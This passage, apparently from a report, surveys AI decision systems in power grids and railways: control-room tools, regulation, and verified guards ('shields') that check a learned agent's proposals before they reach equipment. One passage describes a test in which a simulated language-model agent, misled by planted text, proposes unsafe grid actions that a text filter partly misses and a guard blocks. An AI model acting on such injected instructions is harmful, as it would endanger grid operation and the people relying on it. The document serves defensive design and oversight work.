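RTE staff later took part in AI4REALNET, a project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic funded by the European Union and Switzerland. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the project, discusses an earlier proposal for an agent that warns the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. The warning would give the operator more time to take over, but the operator would get no warning if the agent was confident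 and wrong, which can happen when conditions differ from those in its training.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission company has deployed in its control room. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, developed it. The tool presents several options with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to make operators think about the choice, so they neither trust the tool too much nor ignore it.

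Westerbeck and colleagues developed a tool for grid companies in Germany and Belgium that, like GridOptions, finds its options by searching. It starts with many possible arrangements of circuit breakers, changes them at random and keeps the best ones. Using a simplified calculation, it tests tens of thousands of arrangements per second, including how each would perform if a line or generator failed. At 20,000 per second, it could go through the 1,333,500 possible actions in the earlier 200-breaker example in just over a minute. A more accurate calculation checks the best candidates before planners see them.

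Searching for an arrangement avoids some of the problems of a trained policy. The search starts from the current grid each time, so it needs no retraining when the grid changes. Nobody needs to know why the program tried a particular arrangement, because a conventional calculation shows how that arrangement would affect the grid. However, Westerbeck and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning policy can respond quickly when conditions resemble its training data.

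To save time, the program leaves out short-circuit and stability studies, so planners must run these themselves if needed. Opening many breakers makes the grid less connected and therefore less secure. There is no agreed way to value that loss of security, so the program shows planners several solutions with different amounts of switching.

The savings may also be much smaller on real grids than on test grids. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a conventional optimisation program that researchers tested with German grid companies. Using data from 71 past days, they calculated that switching would have reduced redispatch by about 7%. That could still save a lot of money in Germany, but operators noted that some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort of arranging them with power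 plant staff, and the simulation did not count that effort.

The 60% and 7% figures come from different grids and methods, so readers cannot tell from them whether learning or conventional optimisation is better. To find out, researchers would have to test both on the same days, with the same limits and computing time, and they should also test simple human strategies. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), which uses TenneT data in a simulation, defines two such strategies: change one substation and leave it that way all day, or switch off one particular line all day.

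### Voltage control in Jiangsu

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents Grid Mind, an agent that reads voltages across a grid and chooses a voltage setting for every generator. Staff at State Grid Jiangsu, a regional Chinese grid company, contributed ideas. In 2020, Diao and colleagues described a prototype in the company's control centre that exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. They evaluated it on snapshots of the real grid, which doesn't show that generators followed its orders without anyone's approval.

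In the 2019 experiment, the agent's scores rose during training until it consistently scored well with very few actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that this was because the agent had learned two sets of generator settings that worked in every scenario. An operator with both sets written down would have done about as well without a neural network.

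The agent solved the problem it was given, but the problem was too easy to show whether it could adapt to an unfamiliar situation. An assessor should therefore ask how well the best fixed rule would do on the same test. If the agent does no better, the grid company should use the rule, which people can read and check.

### Rescheduling trains

A learned system should be easier to introduce in railway traffic management than in power dispatch, because a working interlocking blocks conflicting routes and the European software standard does not advise against machine learning at its lowest grade. Even so, most of the published research uses simulators.

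Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite Deutsche Bahn's automatic dispatching assistant as an example of efforts to find better routes for trains more quickly. They also discuss Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, which monitors traffic in real time and offers alternative routes. They do not report how much either system reduces delays. To find out, a railway would have to compare similar disruptions with and without the software, because delays depend heavily on what went wrong.

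European railway operators also launched competitions using Flatland, a simplified railway simulator in which developers can test learned traffic management. Swiss Federal Railways and the Flatland Association both take part in AI4REALNET. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), which AI4REALNET helped fund, uses reinforcement learning to reschedule trains after a disruption.

A good Flatland score is a reason to run more realistic tests. A real dispatcher also has to consider connections, crews' working hours and where passengers can wait. A policy that was never scored on these might improve punctuality by stranding a crew far from its next train.

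*Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) treats each train as a separate decision-maker but avoids opaque models, so staff can find out how and why the system made a particular decision. This could help staff trust the system, because the signallers in Balfe and colleagues' study trusted automatic route setting more when they understood it.

### Rules in North America

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC says it wants the operator to have the final input on actions that AI generates. This fits the existing system, in which NERC certifies control-room operators. Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, similarly described AI in a talk as applied statistics that supports human decisions. NERC's white paper is not a mandatory standard, so a grid company cannot be fined for ignoring it.

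Existing standards still apply to a company that uses AI. For example, the company must manage the quality of its real-time data and record changes to its control software. None of these duties requires anyone to show that a trained model makes good decisions.

As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission on 17 September 2026 gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. The companies must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks. Its concerns include invented answers, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

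The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The list will therefore cover everything from customer-service chatbots to software that influences the grid. The list would be more useful if companies also stated what each system may do without approval.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

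The Act is less clear about which grid software is a safety component. Its definition includes software that performs a safety function and software whose failure endangers people or property. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. An AI system that disconnects overloaded lines would probably qualify. A dispatch agent seems to meet the definition because it could cause a blackout, but the grid needs dispatch to function, so the introductory text seems to exclude it.

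The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

The Act treats railways differently because it lists the EU's railway interoperability directive among the laws that keep their own approval systems. Most of the Act's requirements therefore do not apply directly to AI in trains and signalling. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules about AI safety components under that directive. For now, a company that wants to put a learned component into a signalling system mainly has to satisfy the railway approval process, including the independent assessor and the software standard.

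The division between products and organisations also applies here, though less neatly. The Act would bring product requirements to parts of the European grid that have mostly relied on certified companies and staff. Railways already had strict product approval, so lawmakers changed their rules less.

### Technical standards and government guidance

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It classifies uses of AI by how much the AI can affect safety and whether engineers can show that it is safe using existing methods.

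The report classifies AI by how it can affect safety. Its categories include software that makes safety decisions automatically, software that only informs those decisions, AI that engineers use during development, and AI that cannot affect safety because other equipment keeps it separate. A learned program that requests routes from an interlocking could fall into this last category, but only while the interlocking is working.

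TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether known methods can make it safe enough. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, which includes very small models that engineers can analyse completely. The second class needs additional methods. No known set of methods would make the third class safe enough, and a large language model that controlled a grid directly would probably belong there today. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a company cannot claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would contain some.

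In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, lists its four principles: understanding AI, considering whether to use it at all, establishing governance, and keeping people and fail-safe measures in place. Fail-safe measures are harder to design for a grid than for a machine that can stop. The guidance, which is voluntary, also advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

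### The case for giving AI more to do

Supporters mostly argue that grids are becoming too complicated to run in the old way. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, from Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) think that ageing equipment and the growth of small generators demand faster and more adaptable decisions than traditional methods can provide. At the conference session that Khuhro describes, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute said that operators have more data and more scenarios to consider, often with less experience of unusual conditions.

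CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* names data overload and operators' mental workload as problems that AI could reduce. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators. The survey ended in early 2023, so it is too old to show how the industry regards today's language models.

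These are good reasons to give operators better information, but not all of them support letting software act alone. When FirstEnergy lost three major lines over about 36 minutes in August 2003, its operators had time to act but did not know what was happening. A tool that detected the missing alarms and explained the danger could have helped a great deal, even if it could not operate any equipment.

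The argument about speed is stronger in an event like the Iberian blackout, which left operators no time to review a recommendation. But conventional automatic voltage control could correct some of the weaknesses the expert panel found, and engineers can read its rules. A learned agent would have to offer more to justify the extra difficulty of approving it.

### The case for keeping it limited

PJM, which runs the largest wholesale electricity market in the United States, has tried AI for several purposes. In a conference paper, PJM (2024) concluded that AI has enormous potential but that operators will not realise all of it quickly. Jones and colleagues, who want grid operators to adopt AI, acknowledge that 95% of organisations across industries report little or no measurable return on their AI investment. That figure is not specific to grids, and AI can work without making a company money.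 But it is a good reason to ask for results measured against the old method before giving a system more authority.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, find that researchers often validate agents on benchmarks that do not match the demands of real operation. They also find that the field has neither guarantees for conditions that differ from training nor standard ways to measure whether an agent deserves trust. They want graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry. Railways already have such a system in their safety integrity levels, and the European standard's treatment of machine learning shows how hard it will be to fit agents into one.

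CIGRE warns that people could lose their understanding of the grid. It cites World Economic Forum warnings about financial markets, where wide use of AI has reduced the role of human judgement. This risk is a reason to limit how much work operators hand over to AI, even if it is usually right.

Most people on both sides want an operator to approve the AI's actions, at least for now, which limits how much time AI can save. German planners have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions, and Westerbeck and colleagues allow their program up to 15 of those so that people have time to review its proposals. Belgian planners aim to finish in under 30 minutes, so they would have less than 15 minutes for review if the program ran for its full 15. Making the search twice as fast would give them at most another seven and a half minutes if they also need to run a stability study.

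## Putting a verified guard around a learned agent

If people have too little time to review an agent's proposals, a program can check them instead. Railways have worked this way for decades. Automatic route-setting software chooses routes, and the interlocking blocks the unsafe ones. A learned agent could replace the route-setting software. On a grid, a similar program, called a guard, could check the agent's proposals before they reach the power plants.

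### Automatic route setting above the interlocking

British Rail began using a prototype of automatic route setting at Three Bridges, south of London, in 1983. Network Rail's *ARS Specification of Timing Rules* (1999) describes the system as setting routes for trains and monitoring the state of the railway. According to a Network Rail standard listed by GlobalSpec, the route-setting computer shares a network with the signaller's display system. The interlocking processes requests from any device on that network.

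The interlocking applies the same conditions to every request, whatever its source, so engineers can develop the software that chooses requests to a much lower standard than the interlocking that checks them. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note, for example, that the interlocking on the Copenhagen Metro is a SIL 4 function.

Existing route-setting programs are fairly simple. A past president of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, quoted in Modern Railways' *Informed Sources*, wrote that automatic route setting can follow the timetable but "cannot do much more than that". *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano, 2025), written for an EU-funded research programme, outlines a more autonomous version. It recommends adding an independent system that assesses situations in real time, ideally close to the track, and verifies the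 central decisions.

An extra check makes sense because an interlocking enforces only the conditions in its own data. In *Safety Related Incidents and Signaller Workload Increase Caused by Automatic Route Setting* (2022), the rail union RMT blamed automatic route setting for safety incidents and extra work for signallers, even though the interlocking checks every route the software requests.

### Propose, check, then act

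The agent can reach the equipment only through the guard. It sends the guard each proposal in a fixed format, such as "remote plant, 200 MW". The guard reads the current state of the equipment and checks the proposal against a written property, like the invariants that engineers prove for an interlocking. It then passes the proposal on, blocks it, or replaces it with a fallback.

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a guard a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. The shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, which suits an agent with a few dozen possible actions. It can also come after the agent and correct any unsafe choice, which suits an agent with too many possible actions to list.

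Some actions are only probably safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a model and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In one demonstration, an agent crosses a slippery surface beside lava, and the threshold, tested at 1% and 0.1%, determines how far the agent must stay from the edge. The software can also assume the worst about everything the agent does not control.

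### One check at a junction and one on a grid

Suppose an agent at the small junction from the earlier proof proposes clearing the signal for a train on the branch line. The guard checks whether the branch route is locked, whether the points are locked in the reverse position, and whether the shared section of track is empty. If all three are true, the signal clears. Otherwise it stays at stop. Three yes-or-no checks have only eight possible combinations of results, so an engineer can check the whole guard by hand.

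On the two-line grid, suppose the agent proposes taking 260 MW from the remote plant. Each line would carry 130 MW, well below its 200 MW rating. The guard then calculates what would happen if one line failed:

130 + 1 × 130 = 260 MW

The surviving line would carry 60 MW too much, so the guard refuses.

The second check depends on far more information. The guard needs each line's rating, a network model that shows where the power goes after a failure, and a good state estimate. If the estimate wrongly shows both lines in service, the guard would approve 200 MW even though one line would carry all of it with no backup. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of lines. On a grid with 186 lines, each proposal requires 34,410 results, one for each surviving line after each possible failure.

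### A controller that looks for clear track

A guard is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) applies this idea to a train that has to detect whether the track ahead is clear. CLEARSY, the company that develops the B tools, did the work for the International Union of Railways.

A neural network marks the path of the track in a picture from one camera. A conventional program, the safety controller, then searches a picture from a second camera for the edges of rails, but only along the path the network marked. It checks that the two rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the path bends and climbs no more than a real track could. If all these checks pass, it calculates how far the clear track extends. If not, it reports a distance of zero.

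The written property is that the reported distance must never exceed the real one. Henon breaks this into smaller claims: an approved path is clear track, the distance formula is right, the code follows the formula, and the computer runs the code correctly. None of these claims is about the neural network. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes using the B method to develop the controller.

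The developers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulator game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. That accuracy would be far too low for a safety function on its own, but here a wrong path should only slow the train down.

Henon's argument that only clear track can look like two parallel lines this far apart seems too strong. A rock between the rails might not hide either rail, and on a line with several tracks the network could mark the wrong one. The cameras also had no zoom, so the system measured long distances poorly. Henon presents the system as a proof of concept, and Lecomte does not attempt full certification.

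### What checking costs in lost detections

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) measured how many good results a checker rejects. The study used three German shunting-yard signs, each with two semicircles. The angle of the semicircles distinguishes "stop" from the two signs that allow a train to pass. A neural network finds and names a sign, then a conventional program measures the shapes and their angles. If the measurements do not match the named sign, the program rejects the detection.

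On 28,283 generated images, the checker cut the smallest network's false detections from 4,597 to 2. It also cut correct detections from 25,514 to 21,714, a loss of about 15%. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, less time than the network needed. The researchers made the images by pasting distorted copies of a few signs onto railway scenes, so results on a real line could be quite different.

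Losing 15% of correct detections sounds like a cost in punctuality alone, but it can also make a train less safe. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, combined a checker of this kind with a shield for a simulated shunting train. The shield had a map of the signals. It ignored signals detected anywhere else, and it stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. The team ran each arrangement 500 times:

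| Checks in use | Distance travelled (simulator units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| Shield and checker, but the checker skips stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |

Without any checks, the train was perfectly safe because it stopped almost immediately for a nonexistent stop signal. A guard's safety score therefore means little unless developers also report how much of its task the system completes.

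Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. In some runs, the train had already detected a clear signal when the signal changed back to stop. The network recognised the change, but the checker rejected the detection, and the train ran past the signal. Blocking a warning can keep a train moving, unlike blocking an action, which usually leaves it standing still. When the team exempted stop signals from the checker, most of the loss in safety disappeared.

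Of the arrangements that moved the train any distance, even the best produced a dangerous situation in about one run in six. Gruteser and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect network and to signals it missed.

### Shields on simulated grids

Another reason to enforce the grid's limits outside the agent is that an agent trained to respect them can still fail to do so. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests for grid agents, adding operating constraints to the training led to poor performance, and the agents still failed to meet the safety thresholds.

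Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, did that on a small simulated grid. Before each action, the guard simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the guard blocks the action and does nothing instead. Malik then removed a line and measured how long the grid kept running, up to 200 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
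|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with guard | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with guard | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The guard tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy but did not keep the lines within their limits. It blocked an action in about 15% of steps. The third controller, whose policy chose among broader switching plans, rarely needed the guard. On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps with or without a guard, so that test provides little evidence about the guard's effect. The paper still contains an instruction to insert its charts and describes the fallback in two ways, so its numbers deserve some caution.

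Another option is to remove risky actions before training. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) limits its agents to switching actions that are structurally N-1 secure. The agents also do nothing until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a guard for language-model agents. The agent can issue only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. The guard applies the command to a simulated copy of the grid and checks that the network stays connected, that lines and generators stay within their limits, and that not too many customers lose power. If a check fails, the guard blocks the command, lists the violated limits and alerts an operator or a separately certified controller.

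Rafy tested this on a standard grid model with 14 substations and 20 lines. A random generator replaced the language model, and in 500 of the 1,000 trials it imitated an agent misled by planted text. It proposed 421 unsafe actions in those trials. A format check let all 421 through because the commands were correctly written, and a filter that searched for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through and blocked no safe actions in ordinary operation. Nearly all its checks took less than half a millisecond.

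The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to run the guard, so the two had to match. The guard also checks only the state right after the action, without simulating the loss of another line. It would approve 260 MW on the two-line grid because 130 MW per line is within the rating.

### When blocking leaves the grid in trouble

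A railway guard can reject a command by leaving the signal at stop, but a grid guard needs a replacement command. Suppose the city's demand rises from 250 to 300 MW while the remote plant produces 200 MW and the local plant 50 MW. The agent proposes 260 MW from the remote plant and 40 MW from the local one, and the guard rejects the proposal. If the plants' output then stays the same, the city is 50 MW short and other controls have to make up the difference. The guard could instead use the conventional program's answer of 200 MW and 100 MW.

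*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) includes such a default in its definition of a shielded agent, for states in which no action is safe. Keeping a conventional program running for this purpose weakens the case for using the agent. In the two-line example, the conventional answer is the cheapest secure one, so the agent cannot improve on it. Combining the two is more useful for problems such as switching, where a conventional program can find a safe answer in time but perhaps not a very good one.

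A guard can also block an improvement. Suppose one line has tripped and the other is carrying 260 MW, 60 MW above its rating. The remote plant can reduce its output by only 40 MW in the next five minutes, so the agent proposes lowering the line's load to 220 MW. A guard that blocks every action leading to an overload would block this one and leave the line at 260 MW. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) avoids this by comparing each action's risk with that of the safest action available, so at least one action is always allowed. The same rule on the grid would allow the reduction to 220 MW.

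### Harm from doing nothing

A guard that only checks proposed actions cannot prevent harm from an action the agent fails to propose. A similar omission led to a near miss at Ufton, in southern England, on 4 September 2011. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Near miss incident at Ufton Automatic Half Barrier Crossing, Berkshire* (2012), engineers had disabled a level crossing's automatic operation during track work, and an attendant was operating the barriers. The rules required the signaller to speak to the attendant and the train driver before the train reached the crossing. He spoke to neither, probably because he was overloaded, and the train crossed the road at 61 mph with the barriers up, forcing a car to stop suddenly.

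The crossing had no automatic link to the signals, so the interlocking could not hold the train until the barriers were down. The investigators recommended a reminder on the signaller's equipment. For a learned agent, engineers could make the missing step a condition in the guard, which would keep the signal at stop until the attendant confirms that the barriers are down. The guard can enforce only the steps that someone has thought to include.

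On a grid, the danger can grow while the agent does nothing. If the wind drops and each line can safely carry only 180 MW, an existing flow of 200 MW from the remote plant becomes insecure without any new command. Rafy's guard partly covers this, because it treats "do nothing" as a command and checks whether the present state is within limits. But if the check fails, the guard does nothing except raise an alert. A grid company would need the guard to run on a timer and switch to the conventional program if the agent sends no acceptable proposal before a deadline.

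The guard can also cause delay. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* reduces this delay by using the time between decisions to calculate the safety of the next possible actions, so that the results are ready when the agent chooses.

### Harm from a sequence of permitted actions

Suppose the city also has a battery that stores 200 MWh, and its local plant needs an hour to start. To save fuel, the agent shuts the local plant down and supplies the city with 200 MW from the remote plant and 100 MW from the battery. The agent repeats this command every five minutes, and the guard approves it 24 times in two hours because it passes the N-1 check each time. The battery is then empty, the city is 100 MW short, and the local plant still needs an hour to start.

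The mistake became irreversible halfway through, when the battery held 100 MWh, just enough to cover the hour's start-up. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe only if the controller has some way to remain safe from then on, whatever the surroundings do. In this example, that definition would catch the mistake by requiring the battery to hold at least 100 MWh while the plant is off, plus whatever it will supply before the next check.

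Railways have a milder version of the problem. Two eastbound trains can fill both tracks of a passing loop while a westbound train enters the single track ahead of them. The interlocking permits each movement because the track is clear at the time, but then none of the three can continue. They are safe, but someone has to reverse one of them.

Finding all such traps in advance requires a model of everything that could happen next, and the number of possibilities grows with every step. Malik's guard checks only one step ahead, and Malik names longer predictions as future work, particularly for overloads that develop slowly. Engineers can write simple rules for the traps they know, like the one for the battery.

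To guard against unknown traps, they can limit how fast the agent may change anything. If the remote plant's output may rise by only 10 MW every five minutes, an increase from 200 to 260 MW takes half an hour, which gives operators a chance to notice. The limit should not apply to reductions that relieve an overloaded line, because those may be urgent.

### Missing rules and shared data

An interlocking can approve a dangerous movement if its data omit a condition it should check. On 29 December 2008, one day after new signalling entered service at Milton Keynes, a driver saw a signal change from red to green while another train was still on the track ahead. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *RAIB review of the railway industry's investigation of an irregular signal sequence* (2010) reports that the site data for the signal left out the axle counters on that track. The omission followed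 a late change at the boundary between two interlockings, and the designer, checker and tester all missed it.

The investigators knew of similar undetected data errors at four other places between 2005 and 2009. They criticised the industry's own investigation for not considering automatic tools that could compare site data with signalling principles, as SafeCap now does. A guard for a learned agent needs the same automatic checking, since its rules will also change as the railway or grid changes.

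Wrong measurements and ratings are harder to catch. Rafy repeated the experiment with errors in the guard's data. When customers' actual demand differed from the guard's figures by up to 20%, the guard approved 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines' real ratings were 20% below those in its model, it approved 30%. Even with a 5% error in the ratings, it approved about one unsafe action in ten.

These figures come from one small test grid, but they show how much a guard's value depends on its data. The grid agent in the earlier example makes a bad decision about every 35 days. If the guard misses 30% of these, a bad instruction reaches the power plants about every four months. The result could be worse if the agent and the guard share a wrong rating, because the agent would tend to propose the actions that the guard misses.

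The guard can allow for errors by using stricter limits. If it uses only 80% of each line's 200 MW rating, the remote plant can send up to 160 MW, and supplying the city costs $10,200 an hour instead of $9,000. The guard now blocks every proposal between 160 and 200 MW, even though these are good actions. The margin covers small errors, but if the database lists the rating as 260 MW, 80% of that is 208 MW, which is still above the real limit. A second source of data, such as sensors that measure the line's temperature and the wind around it, would be more likely to expose an error that large.

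If an agent makes 288 proposals a day and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of them, operators would see about three good proposals blocked daily. Staff who get used to bypassing the guard may also bypass a correct refusal, as the signaller did at Bad Aibling.

### When the guard depends on learned perception

The junction guard gets its information from track circuits and detectors on the points. On a driverless train, the guard also needs information about whether a person is on the line, which may come from a neural network. If the network misses the person, a proof of the guard's rules does not protect them. In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), CLEARSY argues that safety can rely solely on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works. This holds for clear-track detection because the controller examines the image itself, but it would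 not hold for a guard that accepted a network's report of "no obstacle" without checking it.

Roßbach and Leuschel's checker has the same limit, since it can reject the network's detection of a sign but cannot find a sign the network missed. People are harder to check than signs because they have no fixed shape to measure.

*Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022) discusses several ways to reduce a network's errors. Developers can combine different models, monitor the network while it runs, withhold its output when its confidence is low, or run it on several pictures as the train approaches. Each method reduces some errors, but not those that the models share or that recur from one picture to the next.

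A different kind of sensor avoids some of these shared weaknesses. CLEARSY (2026) has developed a radar system for light rail that scans a section of track, compares the result with a reference image, and tells approaching trains whether the section is free. It does not need to identify the obstacle. The company's announcement gives no error rates, and a change such as fresh snow could make a clear track look abnormal.

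Both CLEARSY systems look for evidence that the track is clear, so they report it as blocked when that evidence is missing. The train can then limit its speed so that it can stop within the distance confirmed clear. With 400 metres confirmed and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, the limit is about 85 km/h, or less once the delay before braking is included. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, it falls to about 43 km/h.
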